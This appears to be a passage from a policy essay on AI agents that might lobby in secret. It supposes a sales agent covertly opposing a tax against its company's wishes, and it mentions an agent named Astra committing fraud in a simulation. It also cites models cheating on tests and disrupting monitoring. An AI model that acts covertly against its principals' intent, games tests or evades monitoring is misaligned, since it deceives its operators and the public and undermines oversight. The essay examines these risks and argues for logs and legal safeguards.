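Suppose the company tells its agent to sell drinks and not to oppose the tax, but the agent secretly works against the tax, which nobody at the company wants, because its training rewarded sales. The history of tobacco can suggest that this possibility is worth testing, but it can't show that it would happen, because cigarette executives knew what they wanted and chose their methods. Direct evidence has to come from AI systems, and so far it consists mainly of models cheating on tests and sometimes disrupting monitoring.

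Many real cases will fall in between. A company might ask for higher sales, leave the method to the agent and never mention politics. The coffee simulation gave its roasters similar freedom, and one added sentence stopped Astra's fraud. Investigators could likewise tell an agent that had begun to lobby to stop. Better instructions might be enough if it obeyed, but its developer would need to retrain it if it carried on in secret.

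Retraining the agent is little help when the operator wants the rule weakened, because the operator would have no reason to ask for retraining. Laws on lobbying, disclosure and liability would have to restrain the operator, as they would if it had hired people instead. Even when the agent acts on its own, a company that profits from the result may not look hard for the cause, so outsiders would need access to the agent's logs then too.
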